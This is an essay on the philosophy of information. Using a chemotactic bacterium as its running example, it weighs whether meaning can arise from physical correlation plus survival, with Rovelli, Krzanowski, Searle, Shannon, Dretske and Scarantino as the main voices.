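# Can Meaning Be Grounded in Physical Correlation? Objective Information, Agent-Relative Information and the Risk of Panpsychism

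## The question and the terms of the dispute

Many bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, a behaviour called chemotaxis. A simplified bacterium might have one internal switch, an arrangement of molecules with two states. In state L the bacterium swims left, and in state R it swims right. Chemicals in the surrounding water set the switch, so the bacterium is usually in L when food is on the left and in R when food is on the right. It therefore finds food more often than it would by swimming at random. Does state L mean "food is on the left"? If so, does it mean this for the bacterium, which has no brain, or only for the biologist who has worked out how the switch operates?

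The example comes from the physicist Carlo Rovelli's *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016), which answers that the state has this meaning for the bacterium itself. The state correlates with the position of the food, and the correlation helps keep the bacterium alive. On Rovelli's account, which builds on a model by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, a correlation that affects survival in this way is meaningful information, whether or not anyone observes it.

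Roman Krzanowski (2020) argues in *Does purely physical information have meaning?* that physical information exists independently of anyone who detects it, but has no meaning until an agent with cognitive abilities gives it some. He thinks that crediting plants and single cells with meaning is "tantamount to proposing some form of panpsychism", roughly the doctrine that mind is present throughout the physical world.

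Much of this disagreement depends on a handful of words, and the two men do not always use them alike.

### Correlation and two kinds of meaning

Two systems are correlated when not every combination of their states is possible, or equally likely. Smoke and fire are correlated, for example, because smoke with no fire nearby is rare. Rovelli points out that two objects are correlated if each could have various colours but the two must always match, and that it is not enough for both to be red. Engineers measure the strength of a correlation in bits, as mutual information. The definition does not refer to a person or a purpose, and examples are easy to find. The colour of the light from a piece of hot metal depends on the metal's temperature, and two particles on the ends of a rope can never be further apart than the rope is long. Rovelli concludes that correlation is too common to be what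 meaning is, so meaning must involve something more specific.

The English verb "mean" has a use that fits plain correlation, as in "smoke means fire". In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) called this the natural sense and contrasted it with the sense in which remarks and signals mean things. His examples were "Those spots mean measles" and a remark that three rings of a bus's bell mean the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and it makes no sense to add that he hasn't got it. With the bell, one can add that the bus is not full and the conductor has made a mistake. The conductor also means something by the rings, while nobody means anything by the spots. And one can put what the bell means in quotation marks, "the bus is full", but not what the spots mean.

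Grice then tried to explain the bell's kind of meaning. A person means something by an utterance, roughly, when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose someone shows Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X. Grice denied that the photograph meant anything in this sense, because it would have made Mr. X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would persuade Mr. X only if he took the person who drew it to be telling him something and not just doodling.

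The bacterium fits neither of Grice's categories. Its switch can be in state L when the food is on the right, and Rovelli says that the information in the state is then "not true". Natural meaning cannot be false in this way. No one intends anything by the switch, so Grice's account of non-natural meaning does not apply either.

Philosophers who try to explain thought in physical terms face the same gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, they want a kind of meaning that can be false, as a sentence can, but that is also *underived*. The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, whereas a thought about percentages has its content without any such agreement. Grice's analysis does not help here, because it explains the meaning of utterances by the intentions of speakers, and an intention is already about something.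 Rovelli wants a very modest version of this underived meaning for the bacterium.

### Aboutness, and for whom

The technical word for being about something is *intentionality*. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for coffee is about coffee. Intending to do something is only one example of intentionality. John Searle, an American philosopher whose work Krzanowski draws on, notes in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that some mental states lack it, such as an anxiety directed at nothing in particular. It is harder to say whether anything other than a mind can have intentionality of its own. Rovelli holds that his definition includes intentionality, since the bacterium's state carries information about something outside the bacterium. Searle holds that every intentional state must be either conscious or able to become conscious. A belief about who is president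 qualifies even while the person who holds it is thinking of something else. By that standard, a bacterium's switch would qualify only if the bacterium were capable of consciousness.

Searle also supplies the two distinctions on which Krzanowski's vocabulary depends, and he states both in Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*.

One distinction concerns how a thing exists. Mountains, molecules and tectonic plates exist regardless of what anyone feels or thinks, and Searle calls them *ontologically objective*. He calls pains, tickles and itches *ontologically subjective* because they exist only insofar as some human or animal experiences them.

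The other distinction concerns whether a feature depends on how people regard it. Force, mass and photosynthesis are *observer-independent*, while being money or a citizen of the United States is *observer-relative*. For a piece of paper to be a twenty-dollar bill, people must think it is money and intend it to be; its physics and chemistry are not enough. Searle's rough test is to ask whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents.

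The test is only rough, as Searle admits, because the two distinctions divide things differently. A world with no conscious agents would contain no pains, so pain seems to fail the test. But a pain hurts whether or not anyone regards it as a pain, so Searle holds that consciousness is observer-independent even though it is ontologically subjective. The same is true of the attitudes that make paper into money. If I think "this is a twenty-dollar bill", I think it whether or not anyone else thinks that I do. Money itself is observer-relative, and it is also ontologically subjective, at least to a degree, because attitudes help create it. Searle's rule is that observer-relativity implies ontological subjectivity. The converse is false, since pain is ontologically subjective but observer-independent.

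Neither "subjective" nor "observer-relative" means "a matter of opinion". Someone who believes that a twenty-dollar bill is a bus ticket is wrong. Searle calls facts about money *epistemically* objective, because their truth does not vary with the opinions of whoever judges them.

These distinctions allow three answers to the opening question. The meaning of state L might be like a mountain, which exists regardless of anyone's experience or attitudes, as Rovelli holds. It might be like a pain, in which case the state means something only if a subject experiences it. Or it might be like money, in which case the biologist gives the state its meaning and the bacterium has none of its own. Searle holds this last view about information in any system that is not conscious. Krzanowski's position is less clear. He calls meaningful information "agent-relative or ontologically subjective", as though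 the two terms were equivalent, and he describes meaning as "created, or attributed" by cognitive capacities. But meaning that an agent creates in having an experience is like a pain, while meaning that an agent attributes to an object is like money. The difference matters because an observer can attribute meaning to a bacterium but cannot have the bacterium's experiences for it.

### How far meaning and mind might spread

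*Pansemanticism* is the view that meaning is everywhere. On this view, a stone that is warm on one side would mean that the sun has been shining on that side, even if no creature ever touched it. This is almost a truism in Grice's natural sense of "mean". The view becomes contentious when the stone is supposed to have the kind of meaning that thoughts have, a claim Rovelli avoids through his survival condition.

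*Biopsychism* is the view that all living things, and only they, have some form of mind. The name goes back to the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel, who in 1892 placed the view between two others, that all matter feels and that only the higher animals do. Evan Thompson (2022) recounts this history in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* and defends, as a live possibility, the weaker view that every organism is able to feel. He sets aside the word "only" because assessing it would mean judging whether machines could feel, which is not his concern.

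*Panpsychism* goes much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes it as the view that mind is "fundamental and ubiquitous in the natural world". A panpsychist need not believe that a rock has a mind, only that the rock's most basic constituents have mental properties. Someone who grants experience to amoebas but denies it to the electrons and quarks that make them up is ordinarily not a panpsychist. The exceptions are philosophers who think the basic reality is a single world-mind and not a collection of particles. Nearly all present-day panpsychists attribute some extremely simple kind of experience to electrons, but few philosophers have defended the claim that electrons have thoughts.

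### The argument from correlation to mind

Krzanowski's commentary is short, and he does not lay out the route from bacteria to panpsychism step by step. Spelled out, the worry runs like this:

1. Correlations are everywhere.
2. Meaning is correlation plus some physical condition.
3. Very simple systems meet the condition.
4. Whatever has meaning has a mind.
5. So minds are nearly everywhere.

Premise 4 needs to be limited to underived meaning, the kind a system has without getting it from anyone else. A printed sentence can have meaning without having a mind, because its meaning comes from the people who write and read it.

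Premise 1 is close to common ground. Rovelli asserts it outright. Krzanowski also holds that information exists wherever there is physical reality, though he identifies it with the organisation of physical things, not with correlation between them. Searle has no reason to object either, since, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he fiercely defended the view that the physical world is independent of its inhabitants.

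Krzanowski rejects premise 2. He holds that no physical condition can turn correlation into meaning, because meaning begins with a cognitive agent. He accepts that cognition is biological and rejects Descartes's separate mental substance, so his objection is to the idea that survival is enough for meaning. Searle also rejects the premise. In a 2013 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he argued that a conscious agent attributes information to a nonconscious system, as he does to his computer.

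How much premise 3 covers depends on the condition in premise 2. Rovelli ties the condition to living organisms, and bacteria meet it while compass needles do not. Thompson also counts bacterial chemotaxis as a case of what he calls sense-making, in which an organism's surroundings matter to it as good or bad for its continued existence. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to define meaningful information for physical systems in general, and their examples include a rock and a hurricane as well as a cell. Their definition applies to more systems, although it may still give the result that a rock has no meaningful information.

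Rovelli rejects premise 4. He writes that his definition does not refer directly to anything mental and that "to have a mind you need a brain". He claims to supply only the first link in a chain from physics to human thought, and that link can exist without the rest. Krzanowski needs premise 4, because without it a bacterium could have meaning but no mind, and his charge of panpsychism would fail. Yet he moves without argument from assigning meaning to plants and cells to assigning them "knowledge, and intelligence (or some derivatives thereof)". Searle does give a reason, since he requires that an intentional state be capable of becoming conscious.

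Thompson's position shows that "mind" in premise 4 is ambiguous. He argues that anything that makes sense of its surroundings as a bacterium does is cognitive, so the premise holds if cognition is enough for a mind. If a mind must be able to feel, the premise is doubtful, because Thompson finds a gap between responding to what is good or bad for an organism and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. He thinks there is a plausible case for closing the gap, but that no one has closed it.

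Some people do not mind the panpsychist conclusion. Searle's opponents in 2013 were the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, and Koch had described their theory of consciousness as "an elaborate version of panpsychism". But they reach panpsychism by tying experience to a special measure of information, without any premises about meaning.

Even if all four premises were true, step 5 would not amount to panpsychism as philosophers now use the word. Minds in every living cell would not make mind a fundamental feature of matter. Krzanowski's examples, plants and single-celled organisms, are all alive, so they support a charge of biopsychism. To reach panpsychism, he would need a version of premise 3 that covers lifeless matter down to its smallest parts.

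## Correlation as a measurable physical quantity

The first of the five steps in that argument, that correlations are everywhere, is the least disputed. It can also be stated exactly, because engineers have known since 1948 how to measure a correlation. That year Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how fast and how accurately a telegraph or telephone line can carry messages. The line has to work for every message people might send, because its designer does not know which ones they will choose. Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, by which he meant that they refer to, or are correlated with, physical or conceptual things. But he set meaning aside: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." What mattered to him was that each message is selected from a set of possible messages.

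*Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949) separates three levels of communication problem. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether that meaning leads the receiver to act as the sender wished. Shannon's theory applies in the first instance to level A, and Weaver warned against confusing its "information" with meaning. If someone can send only the whole King James Bible or the word "Yes", one on-off signal is enough for either, so the choice between them amounts to a single bit.

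Weaver still thought the theory had something to offer at the higher levels. Part of his case is hard to deny, since no meaning gets through unless the symbols do. He also held that the theory of level A is to a significant degree a theory of levels B and C. His own example counts against this claim, because the message carries one bit whether it is scripture or a single syllable. Rovelli's proposal could be described as an attempt to reach level B through something like level C, since it tries to explain meaning by what a correlation does for the organism that has it.

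### Entropy and the bit

Shannon measured the information produced by a choice among N equally likely possibilities as log₂ N bits, which is the number of halvings that cut N possibilities down to one. A fair coin gives 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options gives 3, and a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* uses Poe's raven as the limiting case. The raven answers every question with "nevermore", so it has one possible answer and produces log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

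Two punched cards together have far more than twice as many possible states as one card, because the numbers of states multiply, but they should count as storing twice as much information. Taking the logarithm of the number of states gives this result because it turns multiplication into addition.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome with probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome counts for more than a common one. The *entropy* H is the average over all the outcomes:

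H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely letters. If A is coded as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, a long message also needs an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, and Shannon proved that no code can do better.

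He also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three natural requirements for a measure of uncertainty. Small changes in the probabilities must change the measure only slightly, having more equally likely options must increase it, and splitting one choice into two successive choices must leave the total uncertainty unchanged. He put little weight on this proof and thought the real justification for the definitions was what followed from them.

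The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the receiver can be a simple machine and that psychological states do not affect the calculation of H, although Shannon called what H measures "uncertainty", which suggests a mind in doubt.

### Mutual information

Most lines are noisy. Shannon imagined one that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally common, and gets one digit in a hundred wrong at random. This line transmits less than 990 bits of information a second, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the output were unrelated to the input, half the digits would still match by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin. Subtracting the errors would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the line transmitted no information.

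So Shannon subtracted something else, the uncertainty that remains about the digit sent when one has the digit received. For the line with 1% errors this is 0.081 bits per digit, and about 919 bits a second get through. The general quantity, for any two variables X and Y, is now called their *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, given the value of Y.

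The variables need not belong to a telegraph. Consider a detector for a condition that is present half the time, and let the detector be right 90% of the time, whether or not the condition is present. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Detector off | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Without a reading, the condition has an entropy of 1 bit. Given a reading, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits. A detector that is right nine times out of ten therefore carries just over half the information of a perfect one.

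Rovelli starts from a simpler case, in which counting is enough. Each end of a compass needle can be a north pole or a south pole. That gives four conceivable combinations, NN, NS, SN and SS, but the laws of magnetism exclude NN and SS, so the state of one end determines the state of the other. He defines the *relative information* of two systems as the logarithm of the number of conceivable combinations minus the logarithm of the number that physics allows. For the two ends of the needle, this is log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

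Counting would give zero for the detector, because all four of its combinations are possible. Rovelli extends the definition to cover such cases. Two variables are correlated when their joint probabilities differ from the products of their separate probabilities, and the amount of correlation is the difference between the entropies of these two distributions. If the detector were independent of the condition, each cell of the table would contain 0.25, and the entropy would be 2 bits. The entropy of the actual table is 1.469 bits, so the difference is again 0.531. Rovelli says it would probably be better at this stage to drop the word "information" and speak of "correlation", since that is all it is.

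### What the number leaves out

A thought can be about Paris without Paris being about the thought. Mutual information, by contrast, is symmetric for any two variables, so exchanging the rows and columns of the table still gives 0.531 bits. A bacterium's switch has exactly as much information about the food as the food has about the switch, but it would be odd to conclude that the food means "the switch is in state L".

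Mutual information also doesn't depend on which state of one system goes with which state of the other. A detector that is wrong 90% of the time also carries 0.531 bits, and one that is always wrong carries a full bit, since anyone who knew about the fault could reverse the readings. If a mutation made a bacterium swim away from food as reliably as its ancestors swam towards it, the mutual information between switch and food would stay the same, but the bacterium would starve.

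Rovelli looked for something more specific than correlation because correlation is so abundant. According to him, correlations can come from physical laws, particular mechanisms or the past history of the things correlated, and none of these sources is peculiar to life. Living and nonliving things can also have the same amount of correlation. The two ends of a compass share 1 bit, and so do a switch that never errs and food that is equally often on the left and on the right. The number of bits therefore can't explain why the bacterium is a better candidate for meaning than the compass.

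Finally, a quantity of bits is neither true nor false. If the detector comes on when the condition is absent, that reading is an error, but the figure is still 0.531 bits, because it already allows for one error in ten. Weaver made the related point that Shannon's concept of information applies to the situation as a whole and not to individual messages, as the concept of meaning would. So misrepresentation, in which a state means that something is so when it is not, must come from something other than the amount of correlation.

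### Who draws up the table?

Rovelli can accept all these reasons for thinking that mutual information is not meaning, since he needs it only as a physical ingredient of meaning. But it is fair to ask how physical that ingredient is, because mutual information is calculated from a table of probabilities, and someone has to decide what goes in the table.

Suppose a bacterium's switch always matches the side its food is on. The food is equally likely to be on either side and, whichever side it is on, equally likely to be near or far. If a biologist records which side the food is on, the mutual information between her record and the switch is 1 bit, but if she records only whether the food is near or far, it is zero. The bacterium and the food are the same in both cases, so we can't say how much information the bacterium has about its food until we specify which feature of the food we mean.

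Mutual information also depends on how finely the states are described. A thermometer marked in single degrees may share several bits with the temperature of a living room. If one records only whether each is above or below freezing, and the room never freezes, they share none. Lumping states together can lower the mutual information but can never raise it. Rovelli has to lump some states too, because he describes an organism with far fewer variables than it would take to give the position of every water molecule in a cell.

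None of this makes the answers a matter of opinion. Asking for a man's height gives a different number from asking for his weight, but neither number depends on who asks. The probabilities are more of a problem, because how common a condition is depends on where and over what period one counts. If the condition the detector responds to is present only 1% of the time, the mutual information falls from 0.531 bits to about 0.025, even though the detector is as reliable as before.

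Shannon gave the example of a machine that calculates the digits of π, which has zero entropy because each digit is fixed in advance. An engineer who wants a line able to carry any string of digits may nevertheless treat them as random, at log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits each. In such cases, Shannon wrote, we can "choose to ignore" some or all of what we know about the source. This is harmless for the engineer but awkward for anyone who thinks that bits exist in nature, because it suggests that a probability between 0 and 1 may reflect what a description omits. Krzanowski asks whether information is really probabilistic, or whether the probabilities only express how opaque the phenomenon is to those who study it.

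Rovelli's partial answer is that correlation is defined by how things could be, not by how they are. A compass at one moment is in one state, say NS, and a single state contains no correlation. The bit appears only when we compare the states that physics allows with those it forbids. Rovelli thinks the definition is still physical, because physics is about possibilities throughout. A system's *phase space*, for example, is the set of configurations it could be in. He suggests that perhaps the simplest way to understand such possibilities is that nature repeats itself. All stones fall in much the same way, and the same stone falls the same way each time, so we can build a space of possibilities from many actual cases.

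Rovelli then raises what he calls "a small red flag", which is that we do not know how much of this structure of possibilities belongs to nature and how much we impose on it. He adds that the structure could come from the meaningful information he is trying to define. That would be circular, because meaning would depend on correlation, correlation on a space of possibilities, and that space on creatures for whom things already have meaning. The circularity might be harmless if possibilities are like mountains, which existed before anyone had a concept of them, but Rovelli leaves open whether they are.

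### Senders and receivers

Krzanowski also objects that by borrowing Shannon's formula, Rovelli implicitly adopts Shannon's whole model of communication, in which agents create or exchange information. If he is right, Rovelli has not derived meaning from physics alone, because his starting point already included agents.

The formula does not seem to require a sender or a receiver. Shannon's paper describes a source, a transmitter, a receiver and a destination, although he allows that the destination may be a "person (or thing)". But the calculation for the detector used only four probabilities, which could equally have described rain in two neighbouring valleys. Mutual information is defined for any joint distribution. Its symmetry was a defect in an account of meaning, but it helps Rovelli here, because a formula that gives the same result whichever variable one calls the sender cannot depend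 on there being a sender. Shannon also noted that H has the same form as entropy in statistical mechanics, where the probabilities concern which state a physical system is in and no communication is involved.

Krzanowski also objects that Rovelli makes physical information relative when physical things ought to be absolute. He says that the approach excludes information as "an intrinsic, not agent-relative, feature of physical phenomena". A correlation is not intrinsic to either of the things correlated, since one end of a compass, considered alone, has no information about anything. But the distance between two rocks is not intrinsic to either rock, and it does not depend on any agent. Krzanowski wrongly treats "not intrinsic" and "agent-relative" as the same. This reply does not answer his question about probability, which matters more when one tries to say *what* information a signal carries,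 as opposed to how much.

### From an amount to a content

The best-known attempt to ground meaning using Shannon's theory is the philosopher Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) begins from the fact that communication theory deals in averages. If we can say how many bits there are in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and in the news that his daughter is getting married, we can average the two numbers, but we cannot average the news itself. A philosopher of mind needs the content of a particular signal, something that can be put in a sentence.

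By Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone. Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given its reading, the probability that some is left is 1.

Unlike mutual information, this relation can hold in only one direction. Suppose the gauge never reads above empty when the tank has no petrol, but sometimes sticks at empty when it does. A reading above empty then carries the information that there is petrol, but the presence of petrol does not carry the information that the gauge reads above empty.

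The probability also has to reflect a lawful connection and not a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries information about the temperature there. It carries none about a room in another house, even if both are at 72 degrees, because it would have read 72 whatever the temperature in the other house. Dretske inferred that if every sphere in a collection is plastic by accident, a signal can carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Beliefs are similar, since one can believe that a man is one's cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if he is both. Dretske concluded that information of this kind already has a degree of intentionality, even when no mind is involved.

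The degree is low because one signal carries many pieces of information at once. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. A statement has a more definite meaning. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words may carry the information that he speaks English, but that is not what they mean. Dretske's information also cannot be false. He was happy with that, and wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

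He had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1:

- If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F, at 0.91, and the information that s is G, at 0.91, yet fail to carry the information that s is both, because the probability of the two together can be below 0.9.
- Information ought to survive copying, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Two links of 0.91 can make a chain weaker than 0.9.
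- Information ought to be able to give knowledge. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know, without looking, that it is red.

Dretske's definition has a serious drawback. A detector that is right 90% of the time shares 0.531 bits with the condition it detects, but under his definition it never carries the information that the condition is present.

### The shell game and what the receiver knows

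Dretske wanted information to be objective because he wanted to explain minds with it. He called it the "raw material out of which minds were manufactured". If information were something minds read into meaningless events, he argued, the explanation would assume the ability to interpret that it was meant to explain. But his definition of information includes k, what a receiver knows, which seems to presuppose a mind.

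His own shell game shows how much difference k makes. A peanut is under one of four shells, each equally likely. One player has already looked under the first two shells and found them empty. A second player has not looked under any. Both watch as someone turns over the third shell, which is also empty. For the first player, two possibilities become one, which is log₂ 2 − log₂ 1 = 1 bit. The probability that the peanut is under the fourth shell rises from 1/2 to 1, so the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is there. For the second player, four possibilities become three, which is log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.415 bits. The probability rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, so the empty shell does not carry that information to the second player.

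This does not make information subjective in the sense that the players can decide what the empty shell tells them. If the first player missed the obvious inference, the shell would still carry the information. If the second were convinced that it settles where the peanut is, he would be wrong. Dretske later compared the case to weight, which is objective even though a person weighs less on the moon than on earth. The comparison holds up to a point, but weight is relative to a gravitational field, while information, on this definition, is relative to somebody's knowledge. Something can therefore be objective in Dretske's sense and still not exist without minds.

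Dretske argued that k can be eliminated by applying the definition repeatedly. The first player knows that two shells are empty because of earlier signals, which carried their information relative to still earlier knowledge, and so on until no prior knowledge is needed. Andrea Scarantino remarks in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever worked out the details.

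In the shell game at least, one can describe the difference between the players without the word "know". The first player's brain is in a state that correlates with what was under the first two shells. That brain state and the empty third shell together fix where the peanut is, though the third shell alone does not. So k is another correlation, between the shells and a memory, and the information belongs to the larger system. A bacterium could have k in this sense. But neither player learns from looking under a shell that there are four shells and one peanut. Those facts define the space of possibilities, which again raises the question Rovelli left open, whether that space belongs to nature or to us.

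### Information without certainty

Scarantino's main objection to Dretske is that he requires a signal to give what it indicates a probability of 1. A ringing doorbell does not guarantee a visitor, because children sometimes press the button and run away. Monkeys' alarm calls do not guarantee eagles, and frowns do not guarantee anger. If signals had to meet this requirement to carry information, almost none of the signals animals rely on would carry any.

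He weakens the requirement, so that a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to a set of background data. He measures the change as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. When the detector comes on, the probability that the condition is present goes from 0.5 to 0.9, which is log₂ 1.8, or +0.85 bits. The probability that it is absent goes from 0.5 to 0.1, which is log₂ 0.2, or −2.32 bits. The condition is present nine times in ten when the detector comes on, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, which matches Shannon's 0.531 bits up to rounding.

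The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already identified the content of a signal with the list of these changes in probability. Scarantino objects that such a list leaves out which states the numbers describe, so two signals about different matters could have the same content. He adds the states and their final probabilities, because an animal needs to know how likely the eagle is now as well as how much likelier it has become.

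On this account a signal can carry information about something that is not there. An alarm call with no eagle around still raises the probability of an eagle. The philosopher Ruth Millikan rejects this and holds that black clouds are a sign of rain only if rain follows. Scarantino replies that the call truly indicates that an eagle has become more probable, whether or not one is present. He also argues against her view with an example in which fever raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99 and that of flu from 0.1 to 0.1001. If a feverish patient turns out to have flu, Millikan's rule implies that the fever was a sign of flu and not of measles. The example is persuasive, but Scarantino's own view does not account for error either, because a call that truly indicates a high probability of eagles is not false.

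Scarantino also accepts correlations that hold by coincidence, whereas Millikan, in her earlier work, and Nicholas Shea, who turned her idea into a formula, require that a correlation hold for a reason. If all the coins in a certain pocket happen to be silver, and one's background data include this, then learning that a coin came from that pocket carries the information that it is silver. He says such correlations are unreliable but still provide information.

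All of these accounts need probabilities, and Scarantino is unusually frank about how hard it is to say what they are. If they are frequencies, they depend on which cases we count. Some bacteria carry tiny magnets and swim along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes them north and downwards, into the low-oxygen water that suits them. Among bacteria in northern waters, there is usually less oxygen to the north when the magnets point north. Across the whole ocean this is true less often, because in southern waters there is less oxygen in the opposite direction. Millikan points out that one could equally well count inside an arbitrary star-shaped patch of sea centred on the bacterium. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which cases to count the *reference class problem*.

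Scarantino gives up frequencies and treats the probability as the degree of belief that would be rational given the signal and the background data. Once the data are fixed, so is the probability, whatever anyone thinks. He concludes that information is mind-dependent but objective, as a tree is objectively climbable for a squirrel. The comparison is slightly misleading, because climbability depends on physical features such as claws and bark, while the probability is defined by rational belief, which already has content. Someone willing to take minds for granted can accept Scarantino's probabilities, but Rovelli cannot use them to explain how content arises.

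That leaves Rovelli with frequencies, or some other physical kind of probability, so he has to say which cases to count. Millikan proposes that the right reference class is the cases that the animal, or its species, has actually sampled in using the signal. Scarantino takes this as a step towards his own view, because it makes information depend on the data available to the recipient. The proposal can also be read more physically, since where a lineage of bacteria has lived and what the water was like there are facts about the past that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. On either reading, though, the organism determines which probabilities count. The size of the correlation then depends on the organism's history, so a bacterium and a compass no longer have correlations in quite the same way.

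## Survival as what makes a correlation meaningful

Counting bits cannot distinguish a bacterium's switch from a compass needle, but considering what would happen if the correlation broke may help. If the switch stopped matching the food, the bacterium would be more likely to starve, whereas it is hard to say what would count as harm to the needle.

Rovelli built his definition of meaningful information on this difference. He took the idea from a model that Wolpert and Kolchinsky presented at a conference in 2016, and they published a fuller theory in 2018. His definition and theirs differ on which systems can have meaningful information, and both leave more to the person applying them than one would expect of a purely physical definition.

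### Death with and without the correlation

Living things use free energy, which is energy that can do work, to stay away from thermal equilibrium, and they decay towards it soon after they die. Rovelli takes this as the mark of life, though he admits he does so "with quite a degree of arbitrariness". He describes an organism by a limited number of large-scale variables, so its entropy reflects how many microscopic arrangements of its molecules are compatible with their values. While the organism lives, its entropy stays far below the equilibrium value. The line between alive and dead is usually sharp, so Rovelli represents it as an entropy threshold above which the organism counts as dead.

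Now take one variable of the organism, such as the state of the switch, one variable of the environment, such as the side the food is on, and a length of time. Each combination of the two variables gives the organism some probability of being dead when the time is up. Rovelli averages these probabilities, weighting each combination by how often it really occurs, and calls the result P. He then repeats the calculation for an imaginary case in which each variable takes its values as often as before, but independently of the other. This gives P̃ ("P-tilde"), the probability of death with the correlation erased. The difference is what he calls the *significance* of the correlation:

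M = P̃ − P

Suppose the food is equally often on the left and right, the switch is equally often in L and R, and the two match 90% of the time. A bacterium has a 0.2 chance of dying over the period if its switch matches the food's location, and a 0.7 chance if it does not.

| | Frequency with the correlation | Frequency with it erased | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch matches food | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
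| Switch does not match | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Then P = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25, and P̃ = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, so M = 0.20. The correlation saves twenty out of a hundred bacteria. Erasing it changes only the pairing of switch and food, not the amount of food or the strength of the bacteria, so the extra deaths must be due to the lost pairing.

M measures something different from the number of shared bits. The switch and the food share 0.531 bits, the same as for the detector in the previous section. If a mismatch carried a 0.3 chance of death instead of 0.7, the shared bits would not change, but M would fall to 0.04. M also depends on variation. In a pond where the food is always on the left, a bacterium with its switch stuck in L eats well, but M is zero because there is no correlation to erase. This fits Rovelli's view that organisms need correlations because their surroundings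 change in ways that are hard to predict.

Rovelli's formal definition conflicts with his comments on it in the case of the mutant that swims away from food. The mutant's switch matches the food only 10% of the time, so P is 0.65, P̃ is still 0.45 and M is −0.20. The definition makes a correlation "directly meaningful" whenever P̃ differs from P, so the mutant's correlation qualifies. But in his comments Rovelli describes meaningful correlations as the ones that contribute to survival, and the mutant's correlation makes survival less likely.

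### Plenty, truth and signals

When food is everywhere, a bacterium can swim either way and live. If its chance of dying is 0.05 whether or not its switch matches, P and P̃ are both 0.05 and M is zero, though the 0.531 bits remain. It would be strange if the switch lost its meaning whenever the bacterium had enough to eat. Rovelli avoids this by calling a correlation indirectly meaningful if erasing it would lower the organism's chance of acquiring information that can be meaningful, "possibly in a different context". He wants this definition to cover reading today's newspaper, which is unlikely to save anyone's life. He also hopes that, as brains, language and society add complexity, information that leads to more information will eventually look like meaning in the full human sense.

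The clause does not quite fit the well-fed bacterium. Rovelli includes it because the same correlation might save the bacterium elsewhere, which is different from helping it to acquire further information. The phrase "possibly in a different context" is also very permissive. A bacterium's temperature correlates with the temperature of the water, and one can imagine surroundings in which that correlation would determine whether the bacterium survives. If imaginary contexts count, nearly every correlation between an organism and its surroundings is meaningful. An obvious remedy is to count only the contexts that the organism or its ancestors have faced.

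M compares two possible futures and does not depend on the past. Krzanowski nevertheless says the Darwinian element is responsible for meaning in Rovelli's definition, and Rovelli's title, with its "+ Evolution", encourages that reading. Natural selection explains why organisms have so many correlations with a high M, but a bacterium that came together by chance this morning would have the same M as an evolved bacterium of identical build.

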